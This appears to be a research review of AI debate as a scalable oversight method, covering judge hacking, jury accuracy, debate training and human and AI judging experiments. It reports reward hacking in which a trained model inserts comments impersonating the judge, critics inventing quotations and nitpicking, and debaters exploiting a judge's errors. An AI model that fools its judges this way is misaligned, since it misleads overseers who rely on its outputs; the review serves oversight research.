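The final check can also fail. Suppose a judge classifies every number from 1 to 100 correctly except 91, which it believes is prime (it is 7 × 13). The range contains 25 primes, but Alice claims 26, counting 91 among them. Bob correctly disputes the false half each time, which leads the debate to 91, where the judge sides with Alice. She wins with this lie every time, although the judge is wrong about only one number. If Alice gave the true count, Bob could win by steering the debate to 91.

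In judge hacking, a debater exploits the judge's systematic errors. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, so a judge must be reliable on the worst claims a debater can steer towards, not just on average. This summary relies on the account in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

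A judge can still be wrong after hearing the correct objection. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 mistakes that an AI judge made on logic problems. Eleven came from the judge's own faulty logic, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw.

Irving and colleagues foresaw a human version of this problem, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They suggested training judges, giving better judges more weight, setting aside questions that people judge badly, and taking a majority vote. Voudouris and colleagues also suggested juries with diverse members.

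A jury of AI judges is more accurate than a single judge only if its members make different mistakes, and AI judges share many of their errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. By majority vote, three judges that good would be right about 97% of the time if their errors were independent, but the best three-judge jury was right only 89.61% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that enlarging a jury made up of one model barely improved its accuracy.

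Carro and colleagues tested juries on debates about little-known technologies. Human juries that gave confident members' votes more weight were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Increasing AI juries from three members to seven did not make them significantly more accurate. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member AI juries from 58.3% to 64.3% when the members were different models, but did not help when they were copies of one model. In juries of copies, members who disagreed with the majority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The debaters argued for assigned statements and did not search for the judge's weak points, so these results show how juries handle ordinary errors, which may be easier to resist than judge hacking.

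### What training by debate has shown

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early success. It used reading questions with two possible answers and assigned each debater a side. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original proposal by training a model to produce its own answers. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward.

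The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Alice wrote a solution, and in the debate version Bob then criticised it. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

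Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a related failure in models that train on their own verdicts.

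With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but declined without it. This matters more than the higher peak because, on tasks with no known answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

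Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players in some such way. Even when told to confirm correct solutions, Bob learned to nitpick them, because Bob got more reward whenever Alice lost votes. In the 2018 game, by contrast, neither side has to argue against the truth.

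In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Bob then often invented quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could reply during training, both the judge's verdicts and Alice's solutions stayed more accurate than with a critique alone. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, had found no benefit from replies without training.

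Wells and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result in a similar experiment on mathematics. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. As in the example of the judge who accepts 30% of right answers, verdicts that would mislead a reader can still push a model towards better answers. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the problems, and suspect this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning.

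It is also unclear whether Bob needs training. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, critics that were not trained alongside Alice were no better than no critic. Gould and colleagues (2026) report that a critic helped but that optimising it added little. They imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts, which may explain the difference. Evidence from mathematics may not apply to questions of judgment, where a judge has no definite answer to find and may find persuasive falsehoods harder to spot.

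### Questioning a single model

Most people checking an AI answer have one model and no opponent to point out its errors. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses what such a person can establish by asking the model questions. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who runs checks to decide whether to accept the claim.

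The claim doesn't change while the person asks the model for details and checks them, for example by comparing a speaker's sessions in a conference schedule with fixed records. The person decides based only on these checks, however persuasive the model's explanations are. They accept the claim once enough checks have passed, and reject it as soon as one fails or if time runs out first.

These rules keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, whatever the model replies. They require knowing how often a check could miss a false claim and how often the person makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate avoid the second requirement by treating human judgments as correct by definition.

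Suppose a schedule has to meet 20 requirements and violates one. Checking one requirement at random misses the violation 95% of the time, so it would take 59 independent random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker, and a debate opponent who knew about the violation could reduce the work to a single check.

Random checks work better when one error affects many of the possible checks. A standard test for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) catches a wrong result at least half the time, so five rounds miss it at most about 3% of the time. Fewer checks also give the person fewer chances to make a mistake. Someone who carries out each check correctly 98% of the time would complete five without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 59 only about 30%.

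Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method with people. In simulations on difficult exam questions, one language model questioned another. For some pairs of models, the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for other pairs they were not.

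## Experiments with judges who read debates

Researchers have tested whether an opponent's objections help a judge by showing debates to people and AI models and counting how often they pick the right answer. The experiments from 2022 to 2024 used human writers or models that are now outdated, so their comparisons between procedures are more likely to apply to newer models than their accuracy figures are.

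### One adviser, two advisers or a debate

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions about science fiction stories. One was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them, although the story never mentions bounty hunters.

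In consultancy, the judge has one adviser, who argues for an assigned answer. The assignment is random, so half the time the adviser has to defend the wrong answer, the one about bounty hunters. It can quote the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and leave out the rest of the story. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it prefers, so an honest adviser defends the wrong answer only if it has misread the story. In double consultancy, the judge gets a separate argument for each answer, but neither adviser replies to the other. In a debate, the other side can reply that the story contains no bounty hunters.

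Most of these experiments use information asymmetry: the arguing systems can read material that the judge cannot, in this case the story. This simulates a future in which AI systems know things that their supervisors don't, and it prevents judges from ignoring the arguments and working out the answer themselves. But it reproduces only a gap in access to information, not the advantage a model has when it reasons better than its judge about the same text.

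### Judges who could read the text

The earliest experiments gave judges limited access to the story rather than none. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three snippets from the story as evidence. 194 online workers then chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look at a story of about 5,000 words. They had only the story for some questions, the story and the snippets for both answers for others, and the story, snippets and arguments for the rest.

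People were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and snippets. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit. The median time was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with snippets and 57 with snippets and arguments. Three extra seconds are too few to read two arguments carefully, though people may have spent less time on the story. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of respondents said they distrusted the arguments.

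Those arguments did not respond to each other, so the two-turn experiment added a counterargument to each. It also replaced the online workers with 16 judges, the better-performing half of a trial group. These judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain.

| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
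| Snippets from both rounds | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Snippets, arguments and counterarguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Arguments also made no difference when Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. The judges probably had little need of the arguments, because they could search the story and use the snippets to see where to look. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, since two raters gave the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10.

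### Human debaters and hidden stories

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judges. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of exact quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. A consultant could write and quote twice as much. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or took a small penalty to continue.

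| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was also imperfect, because the researchers added consultancy about four months after the debates began and the participants changed over that time. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies, but the paper doesn't measure how many minutes they took.

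Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. One person had chosen all the quotes, and the judge could not tell whether contrary evidence had been left out or did not exist. A lack of quoted evidence did not cause these errors, since consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than two debaters did together.

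GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and only 74% if it defended the right one, perhaps because judges who noticed a lie could tell which answer to choose. It also debated poorly, and more than a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. An opponent adds little if the judge can already detect the lies and the opponent brings no new evidence.

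The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, and one who gives the right answer only a 5% chance scores below −4. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, −1.24 in human consultancies and about −1.2 when GPT-4 was the debater or consultant. By this measure, only the human debates were worth reading, because confident mistakes and the penalty for extra rounds cancelled out the benefit of the others.

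### Model debaters and the effect of persuasiveness

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that model debaters did help. They used GPT-4 Turbo on the same kind of questions. Debates ran for three rounds and at most 900 words in total, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The 21 human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The researchers had selected them for agreeing with each other and explaining their choices well, without checking how often they were right.

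| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The comparison formula in the second section converts 88% to a gap of about 1.7 between the true and false sides, compared with about 0.7 for the paired texts about Wikipedia claims. The tasks differ, but verified quotations probably explain much of the difference, since readers of the paired texts could not tell which of ChatGPT's facts were invented.

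Debates took a long time to read. The paper reports 6,476 human judgments and more than a thousand hours of work on them, or an average of at least nine minutes each. Judges' confidence was a useful sign of whether they were right. Keeping only the debate judgments made with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Humans tended to be underconfident after debates, while AI judges were overconfident.

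Khan and colleagues varied persuasiveness by having a model write up to 32 versions of each argument. Another model, which could not see the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. This selection made AI judges more accurate when there were two debaters, but less accurate when there was a single consultant, because it strengthened the consultant's case for wrong answers more than for right ones. Every debater was more persuasive when it defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. Human judges were also less accurate with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5.

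The consultancy results fit Jones and colleagues' suspicion that the truth's advantage will shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. But the debate results suggest that a persuasive opponent can reverse this effect, at least when the judge can trust the quotations. A model that is good at picking passages has more evidence to choose from when the story supports its side.

Another test separated the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments. AI judges were least accurate when debaters could write arguments but not quote, more accurate with both, and most accurate with quotations alone. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. These results match the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which snippets helped and arguments did not. In both experiments, people or models on opposite sides chose the evidence, and their commentary on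 it added little or reduced accuracy.

### Tasks where the judge sees everything

If debate helps because the debaters can see text that the judge can't, the benefit should shrink when they all have the same information, and in early tests by Khan and colleagues it disappeared. They had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions. It was less accurate as a judge than when it answered directly on every set except one about common misconceptions. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did not benefit from GPT-4's debates either.

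Google DeepMind researchers tested this more widely in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models judged, three of them weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro. No people took part, so the experiments did not measure reading time. On three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and questions about images, the debaters and the judge had the same information.

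Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it compared less favorably with letting the judge answer alone. When the article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all the judges did best when they read the article themselves.

When the text-only tasks hid nothing, the result depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
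|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Worse |

The two judges in the middle are the most relevant to supervision, because they were weaker than the debaters but able to follow them. Debate helped these judges a little or not at all. More persuasive debaters again made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller than in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, and it was clearest with hidden articles. The DeepMind researchers suggest that training on ordinary questions had prepared the judges to answer directly, not to weigh a debate. This may be why asking judges to reason step by step before their verdict did not help and sometimes made them less accurate.

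### Debate as a source of training rewards

Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything and did not assign anyone an answer to defend. In their tests, described in the previous section, the proposer and the critic were copies of the same stronger model. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extends the original tests on logic and code to competition mathematics.

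They report macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying right solutions and a score for identifying wrong ones. Someone who accepts every solution from a model that is right 60.8% of the time scores 0.378, because they never identify a wrong one. In the table, a defence is the proposer's further argument for its own solution, and a full debate includes replies from both sides.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Solution only | With defence | With critique | Full debate |
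|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
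| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five pairings that gained from debate, because they compare it with open consultancy (the column with a defence). The five are the two logic pairings, the larger Qwen pairing on both code and mathematics, and gpt-oss on mathematics. But on mathematics, the defence made all three judges worse than seeing the solution alone, and for gpt-oss the debate only undid that harm. Four of the eight pairings gained when debate is compared with the better of the two columns without a critic.

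A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favors procedures where the judge accepts and rejects about equally often, even if the judge is guessing. The researchers responded by taking the share of right solutions that the judge accepted and subtracting the share of wrong solutions it accepted, which gives zero for a judge who guesses. On this measure, the advantage over open consultancy remained significant for all five pairings. Plain accuracy also rose in those five, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

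Debate's advantage depended heavily on how good the judge was on its own. When the researchers replaced the larger Qwen pairing's judge with a model as strong as the debaters, the judge's score on code rose from 0.692 to 0.805 with open consultancy but barely moved with debate (0.833 to 0.837). Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut debate's advantage from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With both changes, the advantage fell to 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

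The judges seem to have improved mainly by following a better-informed critic. In the logic and code pairings where the judge improved, its score ended up within three points of the critic's. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Some of that drop is due to harder questions, on which critics make more mistakes. Even so, a developer who trusted the critic could use its verdict directly and get about the same result.

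A separate judge is most useful when the critic might mislead, and this critic had no incentive to. The commenter similarly called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" instead of an adversarial debate. Judges also differed in whether they checked what the critic wrote. Among its correct verdicts on code, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge also checked less, and neither judge did better on code with a critic.

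### What debate has to beat

Consultancy is an easy procedure to beat because consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts them is right only half the time. Michael and colleagues chose it to represent the worst case of training on human ratings, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones and the model learns only to sound truthful. They acknowledge that a model trained on human ratings may be right more than half the time.

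Judges who read debates can be less accurate than a person who simply accepts the answers of a mostly right model. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of such questions correctly, while human judges who read debates were right 88% of the time. Pooling several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debates to between 95% and 98%. But six judges at nine minutes each would spend 54 minutes on a question, longer than one person needs to read the story.

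Open consultancy is a fairer comparison because the consultant is wrong only when the model is. The DeepMind researchers, who credit the idea to Fabien Roger, analysed it by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. The model's answer was right on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. Judges were about equally likely to follow the consultant whether it was right or wrong.

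A judge who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate can be less accurate than someone who accepts every answer. For example, if an adviser is right 84% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of both its right and wrong answers, the judge is correct in 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 16 = 77.2% of cases, about seven points below someone who accepts everything.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also examines open debate, in which one debater argues for its own answer and the other must argue against it. Judges followed the first debater less often than they followed an open consultant. This made them somewhat less accurate when the debater or consultant was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Paired explanations had the same effect on people, and in both cases overall accuracy depended on how often the AI was right. On the tasks with hidden articles, where the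 model was right most often, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did worse with debate.

People can also improve on a model without an opponent arguing against it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant, a procedure that the DeepMind researchers liken to open consultancy. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. Debate with human judges would need to pass the same test, which none of the debate experiments above included.

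The right comparison for debate depends on how the AI is likely to fail. If it might deceive people on the questions that matter most, its accuracy on ordinary questions is little reassurance, and it is reasonable to test debate against an adviser assigned to lie. If its errors are rare and honest, debate has to make judges more accurate than they would be if they simply accepted the AI's answers. The experiments may also understate the danger of deception, because developers had trained most of these models to be honest, which probably made them less convincing when defending a wrong answer.

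### Whether replies add anything

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears both sides and each side can respond to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compares four procedures, using an AI judge and questions about stories the judge cannot see. In one of them, double consultancy, the judge assesses a consultancy for each answer separately, and the researchers combine the two verdicts. This separates the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of letting them respond to each other.

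| Procedure | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| One for each answer, judged separately | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultancy by 9.0 points on both easy and hard questions. Double consultancy beat it by 8.7 points on easy questions and 5.3 on hard ones. The remaining 3.7 points on hard questions might come from replies. However, the same paper found that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, so the remainder may have another cause, such as how the debaters learned to argue during training.

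Elasky and colleagues also use the name double consultancy for a test in which two models each propose and defend their own solution. This setup gave no significant improvement over one consultant for the larger Qwen models on code, and it made the smaller judge worse. But both models may defend the same solution, so the judge may not hear an opposing case. A single critique supplies one when the critic disagrees, and it gave as much benefit as debate.

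In the pairings that gained on logic and code, replies rarely changed the verdict because judges mostly adopted the critic's view as soon as they saw it. Judges gave the same verdict with and without replies 94% to 99% of the time.

Longer exchanges also helped little in other experiments. Counterarguments did not help the judges in the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, and cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference in the DeepMind tests. AI judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 became clearly less accurate after that. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not change the judges' accuracy.

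There is some evidence on the other side. Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could respond. They don't report how often judges who stopped that early were right, so this doesn't show that waiting would have helped. Human judges seem to want replies. None of the 16 judges Khan and colleagues surveyed said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

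The reading questions may be too short for replies to matter. If one quotation settles what the alien ship wants, a good debater will use it in the opening statement. In the theory of debate, replies are instead meant to narrow a dispute that is too large for the judge to check, as in the example of counting primes. None of these experiments used questions that needed many steps of narrowing, and none both hid the text from human judges and compared the same debates with and without replies.

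## Readers who already lean to one side

The judges who read debates about the alien ship had no prior opinion about its purpose. People who check an AI answer often lean one way, either because they already have a view on the question or because they know the AI's answer and expect it to be right. Readers with confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes, quickly accept the case they agree with and search the other for faults. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Deans-Browne and Singmann in which people's prior beliefs affected their ratings of everyday arguments more than the quality of the arguments did.

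### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

In the best-known demonstration, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 American students, half in favor of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the death penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. One study found a deterrent effect and the other did not. The researchers switched the results for half of the students, so each method supported each side equally often.

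Students in both camps found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, which the researchers called biased assimilation. They also reported that the reading had strengthened their original view, so the same mixed evidence seemed to push the two camps further apart. Psychologists call this attitude polarisation.

Readers can be right to rate a study lower because it contradicts their belief. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and reads two studies, one finding that it does and one finding that it doesn't. Before seeing the results, the reader gives each study a 50% chance of being sound. A sound study always gets the correct result, and an unsound one is equally likely to get either result. By Bayes' rule, the two opposite results cancel out and the reader should stay at 80%. But the reader should now give the agreeing study a 53%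 chance of being sound and the disagreeing one only 13%, because the disagreeing study can be sound only if the reader's belief is wrong.

Using those ratings as fresh evidence would be a mistake. A reader who reweighs the two results by how sound each study now seems counts the original belief twice, and moves from 80% to 91%. The polarisation in this example is therefore unreasonable, even though biased ratings can be reasonable.

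Later research casts doubt on how common polarisation is. The students in the 1979 study rated their own changes in view, and people may say their conviction has grown when it hasn't. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People who read evidence against their view generally moved towards that evidence. If that holds for AI arguments, a reader who starts out wrong will get less from the opposing text than they should, but the text won't usually push them further from the right answer.

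### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the death penalty experiment with two kinds of instruction. Asking people to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not help. Other people were told to consider the opposite by asking themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Their ratings no longer favored their own side, and their views did not polarize.

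Paired AI texts supply an opposing case, but they don't make the reader judge both cases by the same standard. A reader who already believed the false claim about Joe Torre's rank might take the supporting text's mention of Wikipedia as proof but dismiss a similar mention in the refuting text. To consider the opposite, the reader would ask whether a mention of Wikipedia would have convinced them if the text had ranked him fifth. None of the experiments with paired AI texts described so far told readers to do this.

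Another possible remedy is to show the AI's prediction after the other information, so that people form their own view first. Recchia and colleagues mention a review by Bertrand and colleagues that covers such proposals. The delay could reduce a leaning towards the AI, but it would not address beliefs people already held.

### Why it matters what the reader leans towards

The comparison formula from the second section can show how the two leanings differ. Here, a leaning is the extra convincingness, in standard deviations, that the reader adds to the favored text. The table uses a gap of 0.7 between the true side's text and the false side's, about what the 2023 fact-checking experiment implies.

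| Strength of leaning | Accuracy when the leaning is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Overall, if it is right half the time | Overall, if it is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 56% | 68% | 74% |
| 1 | 89% | 42% | 65% | 77% |
| 2 | 97% | 18% | 58% | 77% |

A belief that is right only half the time lowers people's accuracy, and a stronger belief lowers it more. Leaning towards an AI that is right 75% of the time raises overall accuracy, because the AI's record is evidence that its answer is right. But the purpose of having people check is to catch the AI's errors, and this leaning makes them much worse at that. A display that weakens the leaning should therefore help people catch errors, but it may not make them more accurate overall.

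### Leaning towards an AI that is usually right

The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues fits that prediction. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first gave their own answer and a probability, then chatted with GPT-3.5 about the question and could revise both. They were told that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of them read an argument for each answer, written by GPT-4, before the chat.

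The researchers first asked the model every question directly, then gave each person three questions it had answered correctly and one it had not. They also advised participants on how to cross-examine the model, such as by asking about each option in a fresh conversation. Participants spent a median of about seven minutes per question.

| | Chat only | Both arguments, then chat |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
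| Average shift towards the model's answer, in log odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

People were right 55% of the time at the start, a little better than guessing, and 71% of the time at the end across both groups. The improvement did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.43). The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted did significantly worse than the model (69%), while people who also read both arguments did not (73%). This is weak evidence that the arguments helped, because the difference between the two groups could be chance.

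The arguments weakened the leaning. Based on the average shifts in the table, someone who started at 50% would end up 83% sure of the model's answer after only chatting, and 74% sure after chatting and reading both arguments.

In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, people who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001). Each of the 192 people had one such question, and only 72 (37.5%) got it right, which is worse than guessing. If the two groups did equally well on the other questions, the overall difference of four points would come from a 16-point difference on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues saw no matching loss on the questions the model got right. In the fact-checking experiments, however, people who read paired texts rejected more of the right answers.

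The worse Brier score looks odd next to these results. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who only chatted were more confident in the model's answers, usually followed them, and were usually right to do so. The scores probably add up the squared errors for both options, which doubles the scale used earlier. Without that doubling, both groups would have scored worse than if they had been completely certain of every answer. On the doubled scale, someone who always gave the model's answer a 75% chance would score 0.375, almost exactly the score of the group that read both arguments.

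The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome the model's error. In 20, the chat model had supported the right answer this time. In 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. The remaining 12 included lucky guesses and cases where people seemed to have marked the opposite of what they meant. Catching contradictions will probably work less well with newer models, which contradict themselves less often, and a model that was deliberately deceiving people would try to avoid contradictions.

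### Knowing when to defer

Leaning towards the AI does little harm if people overrule it whenever they know better. Recchia and colleagues think this partly explains why the people who chatted with an unreliable assistant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment did so well. The participants may have answered a question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the assistant's.

They found signs of this in the transcripts for one of the two tasks, a test of factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. Long conversations may not have caused the mistakes, since people probably asked more about hard questions. But the pattern gives no sign that the pairs succeeded because of cross-examination. In the other task, the number of messages made no difference. That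 task used long stories that people had no time to finish, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew.

The strategy depends on people having knowledge that the model lacks. As models gain knowledge, people have this advantage on fewer questions, and they contribute nothing on the questions where they defer to the model. Recchia and colleagues chose law, medicine and Lojban partly to prevent people from using the strategy.

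### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

People in the first experiment could not look anything up. In a second one, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers research 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes per question online. Everyone first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. For example, when the model had to choose between the Lojban words *klaku* and *krixa* as a translation of "cry", one question was what each word means.

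The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would have pointed a layperson in a useful direction. Ten people who did the same research without any AI answer averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of the 39 people who earned an extra $15 for every right answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming each one can make the whole answer seem more reliable.

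Another explanation is that the questions GPT-4 gets wrong may be ones on which ordinary web pages also mislead laypeople, so people would have drifted towards the wrong answer even without seeing GPT-4's. Comparing them with people who researched the same questions without AI would help separate the two explanations, though ten people are too few for a reliable comparison. Whatever the cause, more time and access to sources did not undo the effect of a wrong answer.

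Hiding the AI's answer may not remove the leaning either, because people can often guess the answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a person judging whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to share its developers' goals. The judge knows what the model will claim, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is right about so much else. They call this an implicit consultancy effect, because the judge has in effect heard from one adviser before the debate starts.

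They limit their negative findings to the simple methods they tested. They did not test a debate over several turns.

### Leaning towards one's own belief

Debate over several turns has helped people assess claims they already had beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues studied claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people often have strong opinions. They recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Some judges heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides, and others heard one adviser.

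Judges were 4% to 10% more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, depending on the topic, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The benefit also depended on their prior beliefs. On COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream beliefs improved by up to 15.2%, while sceptical judges, who initially misjudged the claims, improved by 4.7%.

Both groups became more accurate, so Rahman and colleagues did not find the polarisation that the 1979 study reported. But the people who needed correcting improved least. If people who start out more accurate also improve more, the gap in accuracy between the groups widens even though both improve. One would expect this pattern from readers who respond to good arguments but give too little weight to unwelcome ones.

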